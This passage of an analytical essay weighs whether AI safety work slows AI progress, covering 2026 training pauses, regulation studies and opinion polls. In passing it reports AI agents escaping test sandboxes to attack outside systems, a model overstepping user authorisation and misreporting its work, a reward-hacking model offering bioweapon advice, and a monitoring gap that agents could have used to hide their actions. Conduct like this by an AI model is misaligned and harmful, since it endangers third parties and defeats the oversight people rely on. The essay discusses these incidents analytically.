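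OpenAI also scrapped an update to Astra in late September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company's reasons were that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done.

In the most recent delay, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text) for its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

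| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | The Mythos Preview training run | Three days of training discarded | Training resumed from an earlier point |
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About four months | Amodei said it cost much of a lead of several months |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month | Faulty environments returned only after repair |
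| After the July attack | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| After the July attack | OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Run restarted, with some smaller runs still on hold |
| August | Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Not stated | Tests resumed by 31 August with new controls |
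| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | Most training resumed by 31 August |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Start planned for January |

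The restart on 28 August comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The August delays probably changed the two companies' relative positions very little, because both had training on hold and neither was gaining on the other at full speed. The later delays did not overlap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while Anthropic was postponing its next training run. There is no sign that either company timed a release to exploit the other's delay, but a company that delays alone can lose customers to a competitor that releases a model in the meantime.

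### The costs that continue after a pause

Permanent safeguards may take more time in the long run than pauses. OpenAI now has automated systems that monitor its models during training and tests. They inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough checks. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

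Suppose half the computing in a hypothetical training run is used for the model to attempt tasks and half for it to learn from the results. Monitoring that adds 20% to the first half would add 10% to the total, so a company with no spare chips would need eleven weeks for a run that used to take ten. Over a year, it would lose nearly five weeks of training, more than twice as much as in a two-week pause.

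By comparison, the direct cost of the July attack was small. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate it cost $4–15 million. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Training models without internet access is another continuing burden. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that it would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. He thought that cutting off the data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them. OpenAI instead built a large indexed collection of saved web pages, and its models now practise on those. This may have removed much of the burden Adler expected, as a better filter did in the earlier invented example. It could still lower capability if models learn less from saved pages than from live websites.

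OpenAI also warned that Astra's safety checks might slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including defending computer systems and sometimes tasks unrelated to security. But Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests in one set of tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the July attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra is also the more capable hacker, so OpenAI improved both safety and capability from one model to the next. The safety work delayed sales of Astra and made it somewhat less convenient to use.

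### Delays caused by safety, or by the lack of it

People who believe that safety slows AI down can cite AI companies' own statements. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow model releases. It had already complained in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

However, most of OpenAI's lost time followed a safety failure. If its agents had stayed in their sandbox in July, OpenAI would have had much less reason to stop training. Its later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Testers often remove such safeguards to find out what a model can do, as Anthropic did in its own tests, so leaving them off during a hacking test is not necessarily careless. Other gaps are harder to excuse. OpenAI had not been monitoring all the training and testing in which models used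 tools. Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and some of its reviewers had dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. Rasmussen described similar unnoticed gaps in defences before industrial accidents.

These two readings compare the pauses with different alternatives. A company that ignored the attack and kept training would have saved two weeks or more, at least until the next attack. A company that had properly isolated its test environments in the spring might not have needed to stop at all. The engineering would probably have taken about as long in April as in August, but engineers could have done much of it while training continued.

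Early safety work doesn't always avoid a stoppage, though. Anthropic chose its freeze in April, before any of the incidents it disclosed in July. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the November delay did not follow an incident either. If he is right, that delay is the clearest case in the table of safety work slowing a firm down, because no accident forced it.

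The safety work done during the April freeze may also have improved the product. To find out what the freeze might have prevented, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and it would give advice on making biological weapons if a grader would reward it. None of the publicly available Claude models put through the same hacking simulations behaved as badly. The experiment exaggerates the danger, since an ordinary training run would mix the faulty tasks with sound ones. A model that has learned to cheat is also less useful to a customer who wants working software, and training on a broken task teaches it nothing useful. Repairing the environments therefore probably made Anthropic's models both safer and more capable, although Anthropic did not measure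 the gain in capability. The freeze did delay the firm, which could not add or change training tasks for a month.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case. A system that goes beyond its instructions and reports its work badly is both a safety problem and a poor assistant. Customers waited nearly two months longer for an update. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher than the original GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at under a third of the cost per task, according to company figures in ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*. Without GPT-6.1's results on the same test, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

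Altman wrote in August that OpenAI expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress", in a post quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. He was conceding that the two goals conflict in the short run. His statement also implies that better safety methods would let OpenAI train more capable models sooner. Money spent on safety research would then serve both goals.

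### Revenue and competitive position

Anthropic's revenue kept growing while parts of its training were on hold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. He considers this growth slow for Anthropic. His explanations include several Claude models that users disliked, strong competition from Astra and perhaps the time of year, but not the pauses.

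The figure is very weak evidence of what the pauses cost. Customers in August were paying for models that Anthropic had trained months earlier, so a delay in training that summer would affect sales, if at all, in later quarters. Because of the same lag, weak models in the third quarter could be partly due to Anthropic moving researchers and engineers to security in the spring. They could just as well be due to ordinary mistakes, since the company was doing many other things.

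The loss of competitive position is easier to estimate roughly. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6–12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead and an eighth to a quarter of a 6–12 month lead. Anthropic would lose that much only if its rivals kept going at full speed and it couldn't make up the time later in training.

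A company that spends time on safety also gains something from it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports on the prospectus that Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. In it, the company said it had delayed pretraining a new model to strengthen its protection against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A competitor that stole the weights would have the model without paying to train it, and Anthropic would lose its lead, so the delay partly served to keep the company ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that responsible practices also helped Anthropic hire. He says that many recruits chose the company because of them, and that rivals became more interested in those practices after hearing this from people who had turned them down.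 His evidence is his own recollection, but frontier developers do compete hard for staff.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also kept releasing products on schedule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The newsletter notes that Anthropic presented much the same delay to investors in October as a business risk and to the public in November as leadership on safety. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but the newsletter concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay harmless.

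The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because a false statement in it could bring legal penalties. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something. The prospectus is less useful for judging how much the delay matters. In it, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue, but companies selling shares routinely list everything that might go wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the prospectus's 335 pages deals with risks.

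OpenAI also had a reason to stress what it had lost by pausing. When its leaders proposed shared safety standards for the industry at the end of November, they said the company had chosen to pause at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants such standards so that companies taking more precautions are not at a disadvantage. It is plausible that the pause hurt OpenAI competitively, but the company's argument for the rules it wants also depends on that claim.

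Outsiders have checked little of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could confirm a future delay if the company showed them its training schedule before changing it, but they could not observe what training would have happened without the delay or how rivals would have responded.

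thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and would do so only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Yet the same document disclosed a delay that Anthropic had chosen alone. Both can be true if the company accepts short delays by itself and reserves long ones for an agreement. Apart from the four months for Mythos, the stoppages with a known end lasted about two months or less. In the race models too, a leading firm can afford precautions up to the size of its lead, and Amodei measures that lead in months. Neither company has yet had to decide whether to stop for a year while its rivals continued.

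## Studies of what regulation does to innovation

The effects of laws are easier to measure than those of companies' own delays, because a law usually starts on a known date or applies only to some firms. Researchers can compare firms before and after the law, or compare firms it covers with firms it doesn't. The strongest studies of this kind concern labour and privacy law, not AI. They provide evidence about firms, industries and national economies, but not about whether safety training weakens a model.

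### A French rule that starts at 50 employees

French law requires companies with 50 or more employees to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to estimate how much such rules reduce innovation, measured by patents.

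They found that the share of firms with patents drops sharply just below 50 employees. They also looked at what happened when demand grew in a firm's export markets, which the firm could not control, because firms just below the threshold might be unusual in other ways. Firms generally responded by patenting more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. These firms seem to have avoided growth that would have brought them under the rules.

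Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit. Suppose a firm with 49 employees makes €1 million a year, and a small improvement to its product would add €20,000 but require two more staff. The rules would then cost the firm about €26,500, so it would be better off without the improvement. A breakthrough that added €100,000 would still be worthwhile, because the firm would keep about €1.07 million.

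The data fit this pattern. The most cited and most novel patents showed no clear drop near the threshold, and only more ordinary ones declined. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the whole economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The estimate falls to 5.3% when they allow for breakthroughs escaping the effect.

The estimate leaves out whatever workers gain from the councils and committees, and it cannot separate the effect of the health and safety duty from the rest. Other research on labour law differs on the direction of the effect. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of US states in which stronger job protection increased innovation, perhaps because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer couldn't easily dismiss them. Another team studied the same changes in state law and found that productivity fell.

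### Europe's data protection law and mobile apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

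Many of the apps that left had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. The missing new apps probably mattered more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. About 200,000 new apps entered the store each quarter in 2016 and 2017. If one in a hundred became popular (an invented figure), that would be 2,000 a quarter. A 47% fall in launches might eliminate only failures if developers could identify them beforehand, but it would also eliminate about 940 of the popular apps if they could not. The result was close to the second case. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%.

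Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%. This is not the law's net effect, because the estimate leaves out the value of privacy. Apps did become less intrusive after the law, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

The comparison is also weaker than the French one. GDPR applies to any company that processes EU residents' data, wherever it is based, so there were few unaffected apps to compare with. Anything else that changed in the Play Store in 2018 could look like an effect of the law. A survey of 650 German developers makes it plausible that the law caused at least part of the decline. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers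 who had left the business.

This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to regulate small AI companies, many of which also launch cheap products without knowing which will sell. It is less relevant to frontier developers, which release a few very expensive models and can spread the cost of compliance over very large sales.

### Rules that prompt innovation

The Porter hypothesis is the best-known argument that regulation can help the firms it restricts. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) argues that people who assume a fixed trade-off between environmental rules and competitiveness overestimate the cost of the rules because they ignore how firms respond. A factory banned from discharging a solvent, for example, might find a way to reuse it and then buy less. The paper calls such savings innovation offsets.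 *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, 2013) describes offsets that cover part of the cost of a rule and sometimes exceed it.

The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that the savings were tiny. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports that they compared the $102 billion the United States spent on controlling pollution in 1992 with offsetting savings of less than $2 billion. This seriously weakens the claim that regulation usually pays for itself. It weakens the original hypothesis less, because that concerned only "properly crafted" standards. But that condition also makes the hypothesis hard to test, since its supporters can blame any costly rule on bad drafting.

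Later tests give it partial support. A 1997 study of US manufacturing industries by Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that higher spending on compliance was followed by more research spending, but found little evidence of more patents. Firms may have been researching how to comply, which is useful but does not necessarily make them more competitive.

In *The Dual Imperative*, Carvão (2024) makes a similar argument about AI. He calls the choice between innovation and regulation a false one because containing catastrophic risks will take new inventions, and regulation can give companies a reason to pay for them. He offers no measurements. The incentive is plausible, but a developer that prevents a one-in-a-thousand disaster sees no savings in its accounts, unlike a factory that reuses its solvent. Offsets are more likely when a safety rule also makes a product more reliable, as Anthropic's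 repair of its faulty training tasks probably did.

A study of American health care bears on the governors' argument that protecting people builds trust in a technology. In 2016 Idris Adjerid and colleagues found that, among US states paying for networks through which hospitals share patients' records, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in working networks. In states without such funding, privacy rules tended to reduce the number of working networks. The result suggests that a protective rule can help adoption when distrust is the main obstacle. The states chose their own laws, however, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

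### What AI rules cost to follow

The available figures for AI laws are mostly forecasts. When the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, it published a study of what compliance would cost for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, the study's estimate was about €29,000, or 17%, if the developer had previously done none of the required work. The Commission's own estimate for suppliers was €6,000–7,000, or about 4%. Much of the gap between high and low estimates comes from different assumptions about how much testing and record-keeping a careful developer would do anyway. The EU has since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet compare firms before and after they comply.

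Forecasts for American state laws have the same weakness. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's broad AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. The institute made the projection before the law took effect.

American frontier laws apply to far fewer companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California's frontier law places its heaviest duties only on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

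Reaching the first threshold, 10^26 operations, would cost roughly $140 million, so a start-up that cannot raise that much would be exempt. This estimate assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, in which case the work would take about 69 million chip-hours.

Suppose that a frontier law requires 20 compliance staff at $400,000 each and a $2 million audit, for a total of $10 million a year, while a general AI law costs every small firm $100,000 a year. These costs are invented. The large developer's revenue is four times Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

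| Company | Annual revenue | Cost of compliance | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer just above the revenue threshold | $500 million | $10 million | 2% |
| Large frontier developer | $67 billion | $10 million | 0.015% |
| Small firm under a general AI law | $2 million | $100,000 | 5% |

Ten frontier developers would spend $100 million in total, and 10,000 small firms would spend $1 billion in total. The general law would also discourage new firms, as GDPR seems to have done. The App Association (2025), a trade group, makes this case against differing state AI laws. It expects them to hurt small businesses most but concedes that the full economic impact is uncertain.

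Besides requiring paperwork, a frontier law could delay releases. If a new model would raise the large developer's revenue by 20%, a one-month delay could cost the company about $1.1 billion, more than a hundred times the cost of the staff and audit. A developer might also stop just short of the law's threshold, as French firms stop at 49 employees, and a model below the threshold could still be dangerous. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $140 million training run would cost $35 million after four years, and the law would start to apply to smaller companies.

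### How a trade group reached $600 billion

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, has published a much larger estimate of what state AI laws cost. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035.

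The smaller part of the total, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts:

1. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years.

2. Workers who use AI are 15% more productive, according to CCIA's own research.

3. Preemption would raise AI adoption among contractors by 20%. CCIA assumes this figure.

4. Multiplying 15% by 20% gives a productivity gain of 3%, and contractors pass all of it on in lower prices. Three per cent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

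The multiplication is correct only if an extra 20% of all workers start using AI. If half already use it and adoption grows by a fifth, an extra 10% of workers start, and the saving falls to about $20 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA bases this figure on *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), which estimated for the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035. That is about $660 billion that year, of which the government would collect 17.3%, or $114 billion. CCIA adds up the extra revenue for each year from 2026 to 2035.

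But Arnon compares an economy that has AI with one that does not. CCIA treats the entire gain he estimates as the effect of preemption, as if state laws would otherwise prevent AI from adding anything to the economy for ten years. Arnon's preliminary estimate is that AI in total would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the decade, less than CCIA attributes to preemption alone.

CCIA argues that differing state laws would slow adoption by delaying product launches, splitting the market and raising legal risk. These effects are plausible, but they imply a delay rather than the loss of the entire gain. If state laws postponed all of AI's economic benefits by one year, the government would lose roughly the final year's $114 billion, about a fifth of CCIA's figure. If the laws reduced the benefits by 5%, the government would lose $28 billion.

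CCIA's total is also sensitive to its inputs. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had used a similar method and reached $269 billion. It assumed a larger productivity gain for contractors than the later version did, and a much smaller one for the economy. CCIA did not measure how state laws had affected adoption in either version. Forty states enacted at least one AI law in 2025 and ten did not, so a researcher could begin by comparing the two groups.

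### Cheap safeguards and the risks they miss

Some rules may burden developers so little that the conflict hardly matters. Herbosch (2026), in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, argues that lawmakers should prefer procedural duties, such as documenting how a model performs and reporting risks, to substantive ones that restrict what developers may build. He thinks the AI Act regulates too broadly. He also doubts that a ban on state AI laws would give companies one clear set of rules, because courts in each state would still apply older law to AI in their own ways.

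Herbosch calls his proposal a Pareto principle, after the rule of thumb that a small share of the effort often produces most of the result. A rule that brings large benefits for a small burden is worthwhile, but it is not a Pareto improvement, because it still imposes some burden.

He gives no figures for that cost, but the Commission's 2021 study, which he cites, does. It attributes about €8,000 of the €29,000 per system to record-keeping and informing users, and about €18,500 to human oversight and making the system accurate and robust. This supports his ranking, although €8,000 is more than a quarter of the total.

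Herbosch tests his argument on discrimination and liability law, where records are especially useful. A job applicant rejected by an AI system often cannot prove why. If the employer must disclose that it used AI and the developer must keep its test results, the applicant has a better chance in court, and other companies have a reason to be careful.

That process works only if the victim can sue and the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 million. Even with better records, it would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on removing the risk, although doing so would benefit society.

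Records also do little to stop a determined criminal from misusing a model, or an agent from escaping during a test. If OpenAI had been required to document its monitoring, it might have noticed the gaps before the July attack, but engineers would still have had to close them. And a developer that has accurately recorded a danger may go ahead anyway because its rivals will.

Herbosch expects records and risk monitoring to help with more advanced systems by keeping regulators informed. That information could make disruptive intervention rarer. If test results showed that one model in ten needed three more months of work, a regulator could delay that model and let the other nine go ahead. Without the results, it would have to delay all ten or none. But the developer of the delayed model would still lose three months, and a duty to keep records does not give the regulator the power to order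 that delay.

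## Surveys and experiments on how framing changes public opinion

Most figures for what AI laws will cost are forecasts, but pollsters can ask people whether they would accept such a cost, and most Americans say yes. Their answers are evidence about what citizens want from national policy, but not about whether safety rules slow AI down, which respondents don't know either. Experiments that vary the wording can show how much people's sense of a conflict depends on how it is described.

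### Polls that ask people to choose

In 2025 Gallup asked US adults whether the government should prioritize maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI capabilities more slowly, or developing capabilities as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Even among Republicans, 79% chose the rules. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, so a sponsor's wish for tighter rules is unlikely to explain the result.

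Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey by the polling company Change Research that mentioned China in its question about AI rules. Of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed on 3–7 April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, a majority in a survey of 2,299 voters preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow down China's AI development.

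Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May which aim should come first in regulating AI. Overall, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. Democrats (83%) and Republicans (77%) put the public interest first at similar rates. Answers differed more by age, with 66% of voters under 30 putting the public interest first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. But the public interest is a much wider goal than safety, so a voter worried about jobs or electricity bills could choose it without thinking about dangerous AI.

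American leadership in AI is also popular when pollsters ask about it alone. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Of these, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. Pew didn't ask respondents to weigh leadership against another goal, so these figures don't show what people would give up for it.

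A year earlier, the research organisation RAND (2025), in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, asked 2,000 people a similar question and described the answer as "a resounding yes". On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated US leadership at 6 or higher. The two surveys may not disagree much, because Pew's figure rises from 43% to 77% if "somewhat important" counts as a yes. A politician who wants to show that the public cares about the race can therefore cite 77%, and an opponent can cite 43% from the same survey.

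Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll in which more Americans supported guardrails on AI than thought it important to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear that AI will take their work, sponsored the poll. Many respondents probably supported both goals, and comparing the goals' popularity does not show which one people would choose.

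### Why these answers cannot show a conflict

A forced-choice question shows which of two goals people would put first if they could not have both, but not whether the goals actually conflict. Suppose a pollster asked whether restaurants should follow hygiene rules even if every meal took an hour longer to arrive. Most people might say yes, but their answers would not be evidence that hygiene rules delay meals by an hour.

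Gallup's 80% could include both people who think safety rules slow AI a great deal and accept this, and people who think the rules barely slow it. Someone who thinks safety rules speed up adoption by building trust, as the state governors argued, would also have to choose the rules, even though they see no trade-off between safety and speed.

The question also leaves out the size of the slowdown. A voter could sensibly accept the small loss of capability at the start of the invented company's curve and refuse the large one at its far end. Respondents who favor developing AI "more slowly" could have in mind a week's delay or a decade's, so their answers can't settle an argument about any particular rule.

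Even when a poll question states a trade-off, respondents may think they are giving up little. Change Research asked voters whether they would risk losing America's AI lead to China, but many Americans don't think the United States is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, and the rest thought the two were about equal or weren't sure.

Gallup's other results suggest that most people want both goals. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. When Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and speed, 80% chose the rules, so at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and a US lead.

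*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 2025) described a specific proposal to 1,202 adults, gave them five arguments on each side, and only then asked whether they favoured it. The proposal would require any new AI program for decisions such as hiring, lending or medical coverage to pass tests by the government or an approved third party. One opposing argument was that so much caution would hurt innovation and lose many of AI's possible benefits. Although 60% found this argument convincing, 79% favoured the proposal, so at least 39% found the argument convincing and still favoured the proposal.

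That is better evidence of a considered choice than Gallup's single question, but respondents were easily convinced. Each of the five opposing arguments persuaded 59–69% of them, and each supporting argument persuaded 77–84%. Some of the final support was also lukewarm. Only 70% rated the proposal above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", so at least nine points of the 79% came from people who rated it 5 or lower. The proposal also concerned everyday decisions about individuals, and opinions on testing the most capable models for catastrophic risks could differ.

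### A choice experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) carried out the largest study of this question, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. If people choose proposals with a certain feature more often, the feature itself must be the reason, because chance decides which other features accompany it.

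Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set, the researchers described the benefits and risks of AI in that area at similar length. A pair might look like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
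| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when its purpose was safety than when it was innovation. They also slightly preferred governments to firms and international to national rules, but the gap for safety was about four times as large as the gap for either of these features. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three areas studied.

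A 12-point gap means that people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. But in about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, people must have chosen safety over innovation by roughly 60% to 40%.

That is a clear preference, but a much weaker one than Gallup's 80% to 9%. The options offered are a more likely reason for the difference than the mix of countries or careless answers. Gallup's respondents could reject safety rules only by agreeing to reduce them, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents could choose a regulation that promoted innovation, and had two other features to weigh. The mix of countries can't explain all of the difference, since the United States was among those with the strongest preference for safety. About 39% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents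 failed a demanding attention check, but removing them made the preferences only slightly stronger.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to rate every proposal on a scale from 1 to 7. Even proposals meant to promote innovation scored above the midpoint on average. People usually put safety first when they had to choose, but they did not object to regulation that promoted innovation. Each proposal had a single purpose, however, so none could serve both goals. The researchers selected the proposals' features partly because they saw them as involving goals that are hard to achieve together. Their experiment therefore measures how people handle a conflict that its design assumes, just as the race models assume one for developers.

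The results in China and India were weaker. In China, the preference for safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese respondents had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The gap was significant when the researchers did not adjust the sample to match the population, so the result is better read as a weak preference for safety than as no preference. The main text describes the Indian preference as modest but real, while the supplement says that it also fell just short of significance after the adjustment.

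Chinese respondents nevertheless gave the strongest support for regulating AI, averaging 5.6 out of 7, against 5.4 in the United States and 4.8 in India. People can evidently want AI regulated without wanting regulation to put safety before innovation. Politicians overlook this difference if they treat every call for rules as opposition to progress.

Among well-educated, high-earning people in professional or managerial jobs, the preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of these advantages. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirming. If it holds, officials and executives, who mostly come from the first group, may overestimate how much innovation the public wants. But the first group in the study consisted of 1,632 ordinary members of online panels, few of whom probably had any say in AI policy.

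Left–right ideology made little difference to the preference for safety, but the preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable. Opinion could therefore shift after an accident. The survey was done seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and repeating it would show whether the attack changed people's priorities.

### How the alternatives change the answer

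The AI Policy Institute, an American group that advocates regulation of advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways on 10–11 June 2026. The AI Policy Institute (2026), in *The AI Safety Majority*, reports that oversight won every time:

| Question | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
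| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Most of the eight questions are about different policies, although the institute calls them framings of one issue. A voter may like mandatory standards and still doubt that the government should run national-security tests. The range from 59% to 78% therefore reflects both the wording and what each policy would do. Two of the questions are similar in substance, and naming a rival approach made little difference between them. A formal review process got 65% when voters simply supported or opposed it, and 68% when the alternative was a lighter-touch approach.

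Some of the wording favours oversight. The mandatory standards option mentioned guardrails to stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and AI from evading human control. The no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, and might have drawn more support if it had mentioned new medicines. The institute says that it set each option against its strongest objection, and that its questions named slower innovation among the costs. It also says that YouGov, an established pollster, got similar results in 2023 when it repeated some of the questions word for word. That is a useful check on the institute's respondents, but it can't show whether the wording was slanted, because YouGov used the same wording.

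The institute's questions about local data centres show most clearly how the alternative offered can change people's answers. Voters preferred a ban to data centres with no AI-specific rules by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was a data centre with safety and security requirements and other protections, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre.

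A voter who prefers a regulated data centre to a ban, and a ban to an unregulated data centre, would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second without being inconsistent. In Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment, by contrast, the options stayed the same and only their description changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about new data centres without offering an alternative, and found 49% opposed and 21% in favour. A campaigner could therefore truthfully report that 57%, 49% or 38% of Americans reject data centres in their area.

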